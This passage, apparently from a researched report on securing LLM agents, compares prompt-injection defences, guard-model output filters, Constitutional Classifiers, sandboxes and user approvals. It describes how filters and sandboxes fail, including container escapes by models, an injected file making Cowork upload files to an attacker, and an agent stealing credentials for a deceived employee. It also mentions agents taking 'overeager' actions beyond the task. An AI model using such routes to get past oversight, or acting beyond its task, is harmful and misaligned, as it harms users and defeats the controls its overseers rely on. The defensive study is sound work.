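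Other designs reduced agents' utility less. With DRIFT, which makes a plan and has a model judge departures from it, the three commercial models completed 30–37% of tasks. ROPE blocks a call only when a sensitive value in it, such as a recipient, comes from untrusted content. In tests by Ma and colleagues, GPT-4o mini completed 43.3% of AgentDyn's tasks with ROPE and 46.7% undefended, and the adaptive attack succeeded against ROPE 2.9% of the time. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, ROPE reduced task completion from 36.7% to 25.0%. Some of the researchers behind AgentDyn also built DRIFT, and some of those behind AutoDojo built ROPE, so independent tests of both would be useful.

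Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with another benchmark, AgentPI, whose tasks depend on what the agent finds as it works. None of the eight defences they tested was trustworthy, useful and fast at once. Agents with execution controls cost up to three times as much to run as an undefended agent, and some of these controls were secure largely because they refused tasks early.

A fixed benchmark can prove that a defence fails and compare defences on the attacks it contains, but it can't put an upper limit on what an attacker will achieve. The AutoDojo results suggest that this limitation matters less for monitors than for detectors. The serious gap in the security evidence concerns attacks that use only permitted actions. AgentDojo is a good guide to utility only if a firm's own tasks are as easy to plan as AgentDojo's.

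### Starting from a harmful command

The experiments above test together whether the model falls for an attack and whether the control then stops it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) isolates the second question by assuming that the agent is already hostile. In this design, a planner drafts commands, a gate checks them against fixed rules, an executor runs only what the gate approved, and an auditor reviews the log. Jing tested it with 117 disguised forbidden commands, for example by writing a protected file's location in an unusual form.

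With no controls, 98.3% of these commands got through. A gate that matched the text of commands against rules reduced this to 43.6%, and the full set of roles reduced it to 30.8%. Adding the operating system's sandbox stopped three-quarters of the remaining commands, leaving 7.7%, because the sandbox restricts what a command can do regardless of how an attacker has written it. The complete system also blocked 6 of 54 legitimate tasks (11.1%), mainly because the gate and the sandbox allowed the agent to use different folders.

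The 7.7% comes from a model of how the sandbox behaves. When Jing ran a subset of the commands on the real sandbox, 5 of the 66 that tested it (7.6%) took effect. The close match is partly luck, since the model had not predicted that any of those five would succeed. One of the five was a genuine escape that deleted a file on a different drive.

Another of Jing's results supports the idea that an approval should cover the exact action. When the executor checked that a file was still identical to the approved version before running it, the design blocked 90.3% of attempts to tamper with an action or its approval, up from 61.3%.

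Jing also tested three hosted models without a monitor, telling them only to seek approval before doing anything dangerous. Between 90% and 100% of the disguised commands got through. These figures treat every request for approval as granted, as if the agent could approve its own requests, so they overstate the danger when a careful person reviews the requests. Jing worked alone on one Windows computer and wrote both the design and the test, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other systems.

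### Whether weak models lose more utility

CaMeL probably preserves less of an agent's utility when the underlying model is weaker. In its designers' test, o3 kept 92% of its undefended utility (77% with CaMeL, 84% without). The five smaller or cheaper models that Ma and colleagues tested kept between 39% and 68%. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept half in a test by Hu and colleagues, but they had reduced the number of times the planner could retry, which lowered its utility by a few points. These results fit CaMeL's reliance on a planner that can program well.

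General ability doesn't reliably predict how much utility a model keeps under CaMeL, though. DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed the most tasks without a defense but kept only 43% of its utility with CaMeL. The models with weaker guardrails lost more utility. The three that were easiest to hijack kept 39–44%, while the two most resistant kept 58% and 68%. With only five models, this could be a coincidence, or the same training may have improved both resistance to hijacking and programming ability.

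Progent shows no such pattern in the AutoDojo results. All five models kept 88–96% of their utility, and GPT-4o mini, the easiest to hijack, was among the least affected. But GPT-4o wrote the rules for all five. Qwen2.5-7B kept only 60% of its utility when it wrote its own rules in the experiment by Narisetty and colleagues.

That 60% comes from runs under attack, so the fairest comparison is with other runs under attack. In such runs, GPT-4o mini completed more tasks with Progent (47.6%) than without it (42.4%), perhaps because the undefended agent so often carried out the attacker's task instead. The two teams used different settings, and no experiment has changed only the model that writes the rules while keeping the agent the same. Still, poor rule-writing is a likely cause of much of Qwen's loss.

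A firm with a weak model might therefore benefit from having a stronger one write the rules. If it hosts its own model to keep data private, it could send the user's request to an outside service, which would write the first set of rules. Updating those rules is harder because the model that writes them then has to see some of what the agent has read.

The results in AgentDyn are inconclusive. With Progent, Llama 3.3 70B kept a third of its utility, a larger share than GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept, but it completed only six tasks without Progent and two with it. Its low starting point may also be due more to the set-up than to its ability, since a version of the same model that Meta had trained to resist injections completed 55% of the tasks.

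## Experiments on output filters

Output filters screen for harmful text, such as a poison recipe, which monitors of an agent's actions do not check. Many companies sell such filters, and a deployer can add one without redesigning the application. Filters' test results are often impressive, but they depend partly on the guardrails of the model being filtered, so a firm whose model has weak guardrails may get worse results.

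### How filters work

The simplest filters apply fixed rules, such as blocking any answer that contains a listed phrase or a number in the format of a payment card. These filters always give the same result for the same text, but they catch only what the rule writer thought of. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested a list of 50 forbidden patterns on 560 dangerous agent actions, and the list missed 85.7% of them.

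A classifier learns from labelled examples to score how likely a text is to be harmful, and the filter blocks any text that scores above a chosen threshold. Small classifiers run in a fraction of a second. Larger ones, called guard models, are language models with extra training in spotting harm. Meta's Llama Guard is one example.

A deployer can also ask a general-purpose language model to judge each answer against a written policy. This makes the policy easy to change, and the judge can reason about an ambiguous case before deciding. But this method is slower, and as Narisetty and colleagues point out, a model that screens for attacks can also be vulnerable to them.

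Many filters check an answer only after it is complete. Others check it as the model writes, either by rescanning the text at short intervals or by using a probe on the model's internal activity, and cut the answer off if it turns harmful.

Products usually pair an output filter with an input filter, which checks the user's request before it reaches the model. Guard models seem to do worse on outputs than on inputs. In *ExpGuard* (2026), six guard models missed an average of 16.2% to 40.5% of harmful prompts and 20.7% to 58.2% of harmful answers, and each of the six did worse on answers. The prompts and answers came from partly different benchmarks, so the comparison is rough. The gap is unexpected because harmful information should be easier to find in the output: an attacker can disguise a request as fiction or research, but a useful answer generally has to contain the information.

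### Missed attacks and false alarms

A filter makes an error when it passes harmful text (a miss, or false negative) or blocks harmless text (a false alarm, or false positive). The miss rate is the share of harmful texts it passes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless texts it blocks.

Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. Suppose a classifier scores 1,000 harmful answers and 1,000 harmless ones on a scale from 0 to 1, with these results:

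| Block answers that score above | Harmful answers missed | Harmless answers blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 300 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 30 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 150 |

*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) describes two ways to choose a threshold. One maximises the sum of the share of harmful texts caught and the share of harmless texts passed, which would favour 0.5 here. The other lowers the threshold until the filter catches every harmful text in the test set. That would mean going below 0.2 and blocking even more harmless answers, and the filter could still miss an attack that wasn't in the test set.

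Most real traffic is harmless, so even a low false-alarm rate affects many people. If a chatbot gives 10,000 harmless answers and 10 harmful ones in a day, the 0.5 threshold would catch 9 of the harmful answers and block 300 of the harmless ones. A firm may therefore set the threshold according to how many false alarms its customers will tolerate, and accept the resulting misses.

A filter can look excellent if a test measures only one kind of error. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 filter set-ups and scored each from 0 to 1. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety scored 1.000 on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones but 0.010 on one of the sets of attacks, evidently because it blocked almost nothing in either set.

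### Checking output before a program uses it

A filter for harmful content checks whether a text could hurt someone who reads it. When the output goes to another program, the deployer needs a different check, usually called output validation, to determine whether the text is safe for that program to process. For example, a content filter will probably not block an instruction to forward a salary file, because the instruction contains nothing offensive.

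*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that the guard model Llama Guard 3 8B flagged 85% of a curated set of policy violations, with false alarms on 9% of harmless cases. It flagged only 54% of the planted instructions in AgentDojo, with a false alarm rate of 10%. Its training covered categories of harmful content, and most hijacking attempts don't fall into any of those categories.

Validation can be stricter because a program needs only certain kinds of output. If the model sorts incoming email into "complaint", "invoice" or "other", the software can reject everything except those three words, and an attacker gains nothing by rephrasing. The fixed menu of charts suggested earlier for the code interpreter works the same way. If a browser will display the answer, NVIDIA suggests removing formatting code and web addresses and, as a last resort, turning off active content altogether.

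Validation checks only the format of an output, so a wrong output in the correct format passes. A hijacked model can label an urgent complaint "other", or supply a stranger's address in the format the mail program expects. The rule-based action checks described earlier should determine whether an email may go to that address.

### A comparison of commercial filters

Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compares the filters of three large, unnamed cloud platforms. Unit 42 is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells AI security products. The team finished the tests before 10 March 2025, so the filters may have changed since.

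The researchers used 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreaks that had previously worked. They set every filter to its strictest level and ran the same language model on all three platforms. They then tested the input and output filters separately.

| Platform | Jailbreaks blocked by the input filter | Harmless prompts blocked by the input filter | Harmful answers caught by the output filter | Harmful answers missed by the output filter |
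|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 0.1% | 9 | 5 |
| 2 | 91% | 0.6% | 13 | 1 |
| 3 | 92% | 13.1% | 8 | 6 |

Platform 3's input filter blocked only two more jailbreaks than Platform 2's, but more than twenty times as many harmless prompts. Of the 131 harmless prompts it blocked, 95 were mathematics questions.

The output filters at first look very good. With only the output filter on, between 95% and 99% of the jailbreaks failed to produce a harmful answer for the user. But the model itself had refused 109 of the 123. The filters had to deal with only the other 14, of which they caught 64%, 93% and 57%. (Elsewhere in the article, Unit 42 gives lower counts of 2, 1 and 0 answers caught, apparently because those exclude prompts that the input filter would have stopped.)

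A filter would have to catch far more harmful answers from a model with weak guardrails. If a model had complied with all 123 jailbreaks and the filters had caught the same shares, about 44, 9 and 53 harmful answers would have reached the user, instead of 5, 1 and 6.

This projection is very uncertain because it rests on 14 cases. Catching 9 of 14 is consistent with a true catch rate from about 35% to 87%. The 14 jailbreaks were the ones that got past a fairly resistant model, so they may be unusually well disguised. A weak model would also comply with cruder requests, and the filter might catch a larger share of those. Even so, a firm with a weak model should ask a vendor what share of harmful answers the filter catches, because the share of attacks that fail is of little use if the vendor measured it with a model that refuses most attacks.

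The low number of false alarms may also depend partly on the model. The output filters blocked at most two answers to harmless prompts, which Unit 42 attributes largely to the model giving safe answers to such prompts. A less carefully trained model may produce more borderline answers for the filter to classify.

### Unfamiliar attacks

Guard models often do much worse on attacks they haven't seen. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten of them on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Most of the new prompts were harmful requests phrased in ordinary professional language. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate model overall, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones.

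Scores on the two sets aren't directly comparable, because well over a third of the public prompts were harmless and nearly all the new ones were harmful. Young's totals imply that Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and about a third of the harmful new ones, so its lower score on the new set does reflect worse detection of harmful prompts. Llama Guard 3 8B's score also fell, by 26 points, but it caught only about a fifth of the harmful prompts in each set. It scored higher on the public set mainly because it correctly let the harmless prompts through.

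No model scored above 51.0% on the new prompts, which Young wrote to be difficult. There were only 145 of them, so the margin of error is about 8 points. Qwen3Guard's score may have dropped because its developers trained it on the public prompts or similar ones, though the experiment can't confirm this. The test covered only prompts, but several of these models also check answers and may have the same weakness there.

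Two of the guard models sometimes answered harmful requests instead of classifying them. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of responses and IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. A deployer can contain this problem by blocking anything that doesn't receive a clear "safe" verdict and never showing the guard model's own text to users.

Detectors of planted instructions can also do well on one benchmark and fail on another. Narisetty and colleagues cite Attention Tracker, a detector that separated attacks from harmless text perfectly on standard benchmarks but missed 69% of the attacks on a different one.

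Attackers who adapt to a defence do better still. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which Cisco's advice cites, reports that adaptive attacks beat most of 12 defences over 90% of the time, although the original evaluations of most of these defences found attack success rates near zero. Layering filters doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline of input and output filters that stopped every standard attack on one set of requests but failed 71% of the time against an attack designed for it.

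Filters still have some use despite these results, because many attackers only try attacks they have found online. But a vendor's score on a static benchmark mainly predicts how well the filter will do against those attackers.

### Delay and false alarms

Kumar and colleagues found that small classifiers added about 0.05 seconds to each check, while language models that reasoned before judging could take over 8 seconds. A few extra seconds may not matter for a report generated overnight, but customers talking to a chatbot would notice the delay.

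Extra checking time doesn't always improve results much. With a simple instruction, Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 2.2 seconds per check on the attack sets. Telling it to reason step by step raised this to 8.6 seconds. Its score on very long prompts improved from 0.546 to 0.769, but its scores on the other four sets of attacks changed little.

Reasoning can also make a judge flag too many harmless prompts. It raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on advanced jailbreaks from 0.823 to 0.949, but lowered its score on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones from 0.963 to 0.821. That could be a bad tradeoff for a hospital or law firm, where ordinary questions often mention drugs or violence.

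Kumar and colleagues work for Enkrypt AI, whose own filters were among the fastest and most accurate in the test. The paper describes filters that check a model's output, but its instructions to the judges concern the user's query, so the accuracy figures may reflect input filtering more than output filtering. Kumar and colleagues conclude that no filter was best on safety, usefulness and speed at once.

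### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed results for filters in a working product. It trained its Constitutional Classifiers on examples that a language model generated from a written list of allowed and prohibited content. The classifiers have a narrow scope and mainly block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early prototype withstood thousands of hours of attacks by human testers but refused too many harmless requests. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the version that followed reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%. Since 86% of the jailbreaks worked without the filter, this is good evidence that a filter can block much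 of what a model fails to refuse.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces an "exchange classifier" that checks the answer together with the request while the model is writing. Earlier versions checked the two separately, so an answer in coded language could look harmless to a filter that hadn't seen the request.

Running an accurate classifier on every conversation takes a lot of computing, so Anthropic split the work into two stages. The first stage uses less computing, screens everything and sends suspicious conversations to a better classifier. Its threshold for flagging a conversation can be low because a false alarm only adds some computing. In the final system, the first stage is a probe on the model's internal activity, which sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

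The table compares the designs. A high-risk attack is one that got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Computing cost relative to the first row | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
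| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The evidence for lower cost is clearer than the evidence for greater robustness. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have yielded about 3.7 high-risk attacks. If discoveries were independent, there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none at that rate. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and the testers' rewards between some rounds.

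In an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, no tester found a universal jailbreak, one that worked on all eight questions, against the final design. Participants in the paid testing programme also found none against the plain two-stage design, but outside experts later did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A well-built filter can evidently make an attack take days of skilled work, a much better result than the published defences achieved against adaptive attackers.

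A firm with an open-weight model can copy part of this approach because it has access to the model's internal activity, which customers of closed models usually lack. Probes also require very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on the open-weight model Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

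Making a probe robust is harder. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) trained a simple probe on Vicuna-7B, an old open-weight model. It blocked 89% of plainly harmful prompts but none from an attacker who knew about it. Anthropic's probe reads every layer of the network instead of one, and the company had a large set of training examples and also paid testers to find gaps. A narrow subject helps too, because a filter for weapons questions can ignore most of what customers ask. A firm that also wants to block abuse, fraud advice and bad medical guidance is unlikely to get a refusal rate as low as 0.05%.

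### What a 90% filter is worth

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual calculation for layered defences. If the layers fail independently, the chance that an attack gets through all of them is the product of their individual failure rates.

Suppose attacks succeed 2% of the time against a strong model and 60% of the time against a weak one, and a filter catches 90% of the harmful answers from either model.

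| | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success without the filter | 2% | 60% |
| Attack success with the filter | 0.2% | 6% |
| At least one success in 100 tries, with the filter | 18% | 99.8% |

The last row uses the repeated-attempts formula from the discussion of robustness tests, assuming that each try is independent. The firm can prevent some of those tries by suspending users when the filter repeatedly blocks the model's answers to them.

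The filter cuts both rates tenfold, but attacks on the weak model with the filter still succeed three times as often as attacks on the strong model without it. By NIST's standard of comparable protection, this filter isn't an adequate compensating control. To match the strong model's unfiltered rate of 2%, the weak model would need a filter that misses no more than 3.3% of harmful answers. To match the strong model with its filter, it would need one that misses no more than 0.33%. The best of the six guard models in *ExpGuard* missed 20.7%, which would leave the weak model's rate at about 12%.

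Some filters stop most attacks in particular tests. In experiments by Alotaibi and Ahmed, attacks on Vicuna succeeded 74% of the time without safeguards and 3% of the time with an 8-billion-parameter guard model. A second type of attack, which used about a thirtieth of the search effort, still succeeded 19% of the time against the same guard. With the guard on, 26% of harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones also went unanswered, compared with 8% for the model alone.

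### Why the filter and the model fail together

The calculation is too optimistic if the attacks that fool the model also tend to fool the filter. The exact formula is

P(harm) = P(model complies) × P(filter misses, given that the model complied)

and the last term may be much higher than the filter's average miss rate.

Suppose an attacker sends 1,000 harmful requests, of which 900 are blunt and 100 are well disguised. The filter catches 95% of the answers to blunt requests and 45% of the answers to disguised ones, so it would catch 90% if the model answered everything. The strong model refuses every blunt request but answers 20 of the disguised ones, and the filter misses 11 of those 20. The attack success rate is therefore 1.1%, over five times the 0.2% predicted by multiplying the model's 2% answer rate by the filter's 10% miss rate. The weak model answers 510 blunt requests and 90 disguised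 ones, and the filter misses about 75 of those 600 answers. Its attack success rate is 7.5%, compared with a predicted 6%.

In this example the overlap raises the strong model's rate by a larger factor, though the weak model is still far more exposed. The factor is larger because the strong model already stops the attacks that the filter catches most easily.

*SAGE* (2026) notes that layers fail together if they share training data, an underlying model or categories of harm. A guard model built on the same open-weight model as the assistant could therefore have the same blind spots. If some share of attacks defeats every layer for a common reason, adding more layers of the same kind can't bring the attack success rate below that share.

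Systems developed separately can still make the same errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a classic experiment by Knight and Leveson in which different people wrote programs to the same specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. It also cites evidence that language models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as judge favours models similar to itself. Having the weak model check its own answers is therefore a poor way to save money.

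Attackers also make the overlap between model failures and filter failures worse. An attacker who can see which answers get through will keep looking for a request that gets past both, even if such requests are rare in ordinary tests.

Yang used the 560 dangerous agent actions to measure how often different kinds of check miss the same actions. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their errors were independent, both would have missed 1.1%, but both missed 5.2%. A set of fixed rules missed 13.4% on its own and 1.3% when combined with one of the judges, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

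This suggests that a second check should work differently from the first. A better score for one check doesn't show how much it will add to the others. When Yang added a pack for cloud systems to the fixed rules, they missed about a fifth fewer actions, but three of the judges together had already caught all the actions this newly blocked. The rules work independently of the judges, but they can still miss many actions. On a set of actions from an unfamiliar field, they missed 52.9%, even though nobody in this experiment was trying to evade them.

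Probes and external classifiers also seem to complement each other. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and an external classifier were less correlated than those of two external classifiers. Combining the probe with the smaller classifier stopped more jailbreaks than combining the two classifiers, and used less compute.

Combining safeguards can reduce attack success less than expected from separate tests of each one. Without the guard model, Alotaibi and Ahmed had six safeguards around Vicuna, and the best one alone held attack success to 65%. From the individual results, they calculated that all six together would lower the rate to 47%, but it was 57% when they attacked the combined system. For Llama 2, which was more resistant, they calculated 1.3% and measured 6.3%.

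There were also more false alarms than predicted. Based on the separate tests, all seven safeguards together were expected to leave 60% of harmless prompts unanswered, but they left 83% unanswered. Some safeguards change the model's instructions or input, and in combination they caused refusals that none had caused alone. The system answered two of the 400 harmless prompts in another set.

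## How sandboxes work and what deployed products show

A sandbox limits the damage that harmful code can do, whether the model wrote it by mistake or because an attacker told it to. Filters lower the chance that a harmful output gets through, but they don't reduce the damage if one does.

The most detailed evidence about deployed sandboxes comes from companies' accounts of their own products, especially Anthropic's May 2026 account of how it contains its model Claude.

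### Three kinds of sandbox

To open a file or network connection, a program must make a request, called a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Sandboxes differ mainly in which kernel handles those requests.

The lightest kind of sandbox runs code on the computer's own kernel but blocks some of the code's requests to it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, which both work this way. The same limits apply to any program the sandboxed code starts, and the sandbox hardly slows anything down. But the code still has direct access to the real kernel. If the kernel has an exploitable flaw, the code is "only one system call away from host compromise", according to gVisor, an open-source sandbox project.

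An attacker who controls the model can also use everything the settings permit. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* explains that Claude Code's sandbox by default lets commands read nearly the whole computer but write only in the folder where the agent is working. The sandbox covers only the commands that the agent runs. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* says that it excludes the agent's own file tools, which follow separate permission rules, and connectors to other services, which run on the computer without restriction. A separate Anthropic tool can put the whole agent inside the same kind of boundary.

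Containers give a program its own view of the files, processes and network. Ordinary containers share the host computer's kernel, so gVisor adds a second kernel between the program and the host's. This second kernel handles the program's system calls itself and never passes one directly to the host kernel. For example, if the program requests its process ID, gVisor looks it up in its own table. To break out, an attacker would have to exploit both kernels, which share no code.

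gVisor's extra kernel slows some programs. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* estimates that pure calculation runs at full speed, but work that constantly opens and closes files can be 10 to 200 times slower. An attacker inside the container can still use any file or network address that the deployer made available to the container. gVisor also doesn't prevent attacks that infer another program's data from the behaviour of a shared processor.

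A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system and kernel. A program called a hypervisor isolates it from the real computer. Full virtual machines use a lot of memory, though stripped-down ones can start in about an eighth of a second. Even if an attacker who controls the model took over everything inside the virtual machine, they could reach only the folders and network routes that connect it to the outside, unless the hypervisor had a flaw.

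Virtual machines usually rank as the strongest option, but gVisor's *Security Model* argues that they aren't automatically safer, because the software that simulates the hardware can have flaws too. gVisor's developers have a reason to say this, since it is an alternative to virtual machines, but Anthropic's deployment guide agrees and rates the isolation of both as excellent if the deployer sets them up correctly.

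Mistakes in setting up a sandbox can matter more than its type. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) planted known weaknesses in ordinary containers. Claude Opus broke out in 49% of runs and the open-weight gpt-oss-120b in 16%. A later Claude model did so well that the test can no longer measure its progress.

### Mounts, credentials and egress controls

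Even the strongest sandbox won't protect the salary file if the file is inside it. A mount makes a folder on the real computer visible in the sandbox. The deployer can make the mount read-only, or let the agent change files but not delete them. Read-only access still exposes any passwords and keys left in the folder, so Anthropic's deployment guide suggests copying in only the files the task needs. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup*, which describes one project's four layers of protection for a coding agent, says that an attacker who knows of a secret in the project folder can still get the agent to read it.

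Credentials are safer outside the sandbox. VentureBeat reports that in most deployments the agent holds its own access tokens, so anyone who hijacks the agent can use them. An agent can also inherit keys from the user's command-line session without anyone deciding to share them. The usual remedy is a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that adds the credential to each outgoing request, so the agent never sees the credential and can't leak it.

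The agent can still use that credential. If the proxy adds the employee's mail credential to every request to the mail service, a hijacked agent can send email without knowing the password. The credential therefore also needs narrow permissions. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, gets a limited token for each session, which can be revoked without affecting the user's own login.

An egress control usually blocks all network traffic except to a list of approved sites. Anthropic's built-in version checks only the name of the site a program requests and can't read the encrypted contents, so code may be able to disguise where it is sending data. A stricter proxy decrypts and inspects the traffic, but it takes more work to set up.

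Anthropic recommends limiting an agent's access to both files and the network, because either limit alone can fail. Without a network limit, the agent can send out anything it can read. If it can change any file, it may be able to alter the system and give itself network access.

For the office assistant, the firm could run the model's code in a container with no network access, a read-only copy of the overnight email and an empty folder for results. If the stranger's message led the model to write code to find the salary file, the code would not find it.

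But the original attack didn't use code. The model called one tool to open the file and another to send it, and such tools often run outside the sandbox with the employee's permissions. A sandbox around the code alone wouldn't have stopped the theft. The firm would have to apply the same limits to the file tool, so that it could open only the folders needed for the current task.

The mail tool is harder to restrict because the assistant has to reach the mail server to do its job. An egress control that allows traffic to the server also allows messages to anyone. The firm therefore needs a rule that checks the recipient of each message, like those in the monitors described earlier. The rule matters most when the employee asks for help with the payroll, since the salary file then has to be in the sandbox.

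### Asking the user for approval

Claude Code originally relied on its users to prevent damage. It could read files freely, but it asked permission before writing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these requests.

Careful users could also have a high approval rate, since most requests from a coding agent are presumably harmless. If 95% of requests deserved approval, a perfectly careful user would approve 95%. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the approved requests were harmful, but it concludes that people review each request less carefully as they see more of them, an effect known as approval fatigue.

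*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that repeated approvals may also reflect pressure to deliver work, and warns against treating them as a sign that the user wants the same decision made automatically in future. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) presents the idea that developers review less closely as requests pile up only as a hypothesis.

A controlled study gives a better idea of how many bad requests people catch. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions. Seven went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

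Showing people fewer approval requests didn't help. In a second group, a model approved some actions and referred the rest to the participants. It referred all seven unrequested actions, but the participants blocked only 53.9% of them. A third group set rules in advance for things like spending money and deleting files, and blocked about 40%. They could have chosen "never", but for 81% of their rules they chose to be asked each time, and they then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

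The actions in the study were mild, and some were arguably useful. In the first group, 30 of 34 people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. The group blocked about 68% of the other actions. People might be more careful with their own money and messages, but an 18-action session is too short to show the fatigue that could build up over months of use.

An approval request also may not contain enough information for a good decision. It typically shows the command but not what the command will do, and a routine-looking command can run harmful code hidden in a file. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the actions had gone through on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't tell the user enough. (Some reports had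 both problems.)

### Fewer prompts inside a sandbox

Anthropic then added the sandbox to Claude Code. Commands that stay within its limits run without a permission prompt, and the user decides only about those that need access to something outside. In Anthropic's internal use, this cut the number of prompts by 84%.

The 84% figure measures how often the agent interrupts people, not how much harm the sandbox prevented. Anthropic also doesn't report whether users judged the remaining requests more carefully. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that automatically approving commands inside a sandbox is safe only if the sandbox is configured correctly.

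Anthropic has also built auto mode, which reviews commands automatically. It blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent does more than the user wanted. Anthropic recommends running it inside a sandbox rather than using it to replace one.

Commands can also run outside the sandbox. If a command fails inside it, Claude Code may ask to run it again without the sandbox, and a tired user could approve a command they should have refused. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it. Administrators can turn off both behaviours, and a firm using a model with weak guardrails should do so.

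### Anthropic's three products

Anthropic uses a different sandbox for each product, depending on what the agent needs to do and whether its users can judge a technical request.

| Product | Where code runs | Sandbox | What a hijacked model can still reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai, a chat service | Anthropic's servers | gVisor container with temporary files | Files in the session and connected services |
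| Claude Code, for programmers | The user's computer | Operating-system restrictions | Most files for reading, the project folder for writing, and approved sites |
| Claude Cowork, for office work | The user's computer | Virtual machine | Shared folders, connected services and approved sites |

The chat service can do the least damage if something goes wrong, but it can't work directly with files on the user's computer. Claude Code can, and Anthropic expects most Claude Code users to understand the commands they approve. It doesn't expect this of office workers, so Cowork's limits don't depend on their judgement. The firm's office assistant has the same kind of users.

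In Cowork's first version, the program that runs the agent was inside the virtual machine, along with the code the agent executed. No component outside could let a command bypass the virtual machine's limits. But if the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working. Anthropic then moved the agent program outside and left only the code inside. Anthropic says this had little effect on security because the virtual machine still restricts the code.

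Anthropic also moved local connectors, which run on the user's own computer, out of the virtual machine. They had been difficult to audit, and some had to work with other programs on the computer. Administrators now decide which ones to allow. If the office assistant read and sent email through such a connector, the virtual machine would not restrict its use of email.

### A theft requested by a deceived user

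In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, Claude stole login credentials in 24 of 25 runs on the instructions of an employee who had been deceived. Many of the controls discussed so far would have had trouble preventing this. A monitor that treats the user's requests as legitimate would have accepted the employee's instructions, and an approval request would have gone to the same employee.

File and network limits apply regardless of who gave the instruction. If the sandbox hides the credentials, Claude can't read them, and if it blocks the attacker's server, Claude can't send them there. Anthropic calls such limits on the environment the only defence that works in this situation. That is slightly too strong. A confidentiality policy like the one in FIDES, though it also limits where data can go, could have stopped the credentials from leaving if someone had labelled them correctly and every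 command had gone through the monitor.

The two limits would not have been equally reliable with the default settings. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read most of the computer, so the network limit may be the only barrier until a firm adds any unprotected credential folders to the list of forbidden locations. Anthropic doesn't report repeating the exercise with the limits in place, so its conclusion is based only on how they work.

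### Flaws that Anthropic disclosed

Three of the flaws in Claude Code that outsiders reported between mid-2025 and January 2026 arose because the program read a project's settings on opening it, before asking whether the developer trusted the folder. The settings could contain commands, so an attacker who had written them could run code before the developer had agreed to anything. Anthropic had treated files on the user's computer as safe to process at that point. It fixed the problem by making the program wait for the user's consent before reading the settings, and now advises developers to treat such files with as much suspicion as a request from the internet.

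Another flaw let data leave Cowork through an approved site. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's service to function, so the egress control allowed that traffic. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in a shared folder could get Claude to upload other files to the attacker's account on the same service. The control let the files through because their destination was approved. Anthropic had assumed that approving a site only let the agent connect to it, but approval also allowed anything that could be done there, including storing files in a stranger's account.

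Anthropic now uses a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token, so it rejects requests that use the attacker's account. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish those requests from any other customer's. This makes it less secure than a check outside the machine, since an attacker who took full control of the virtual machine might be able to tamper with it.

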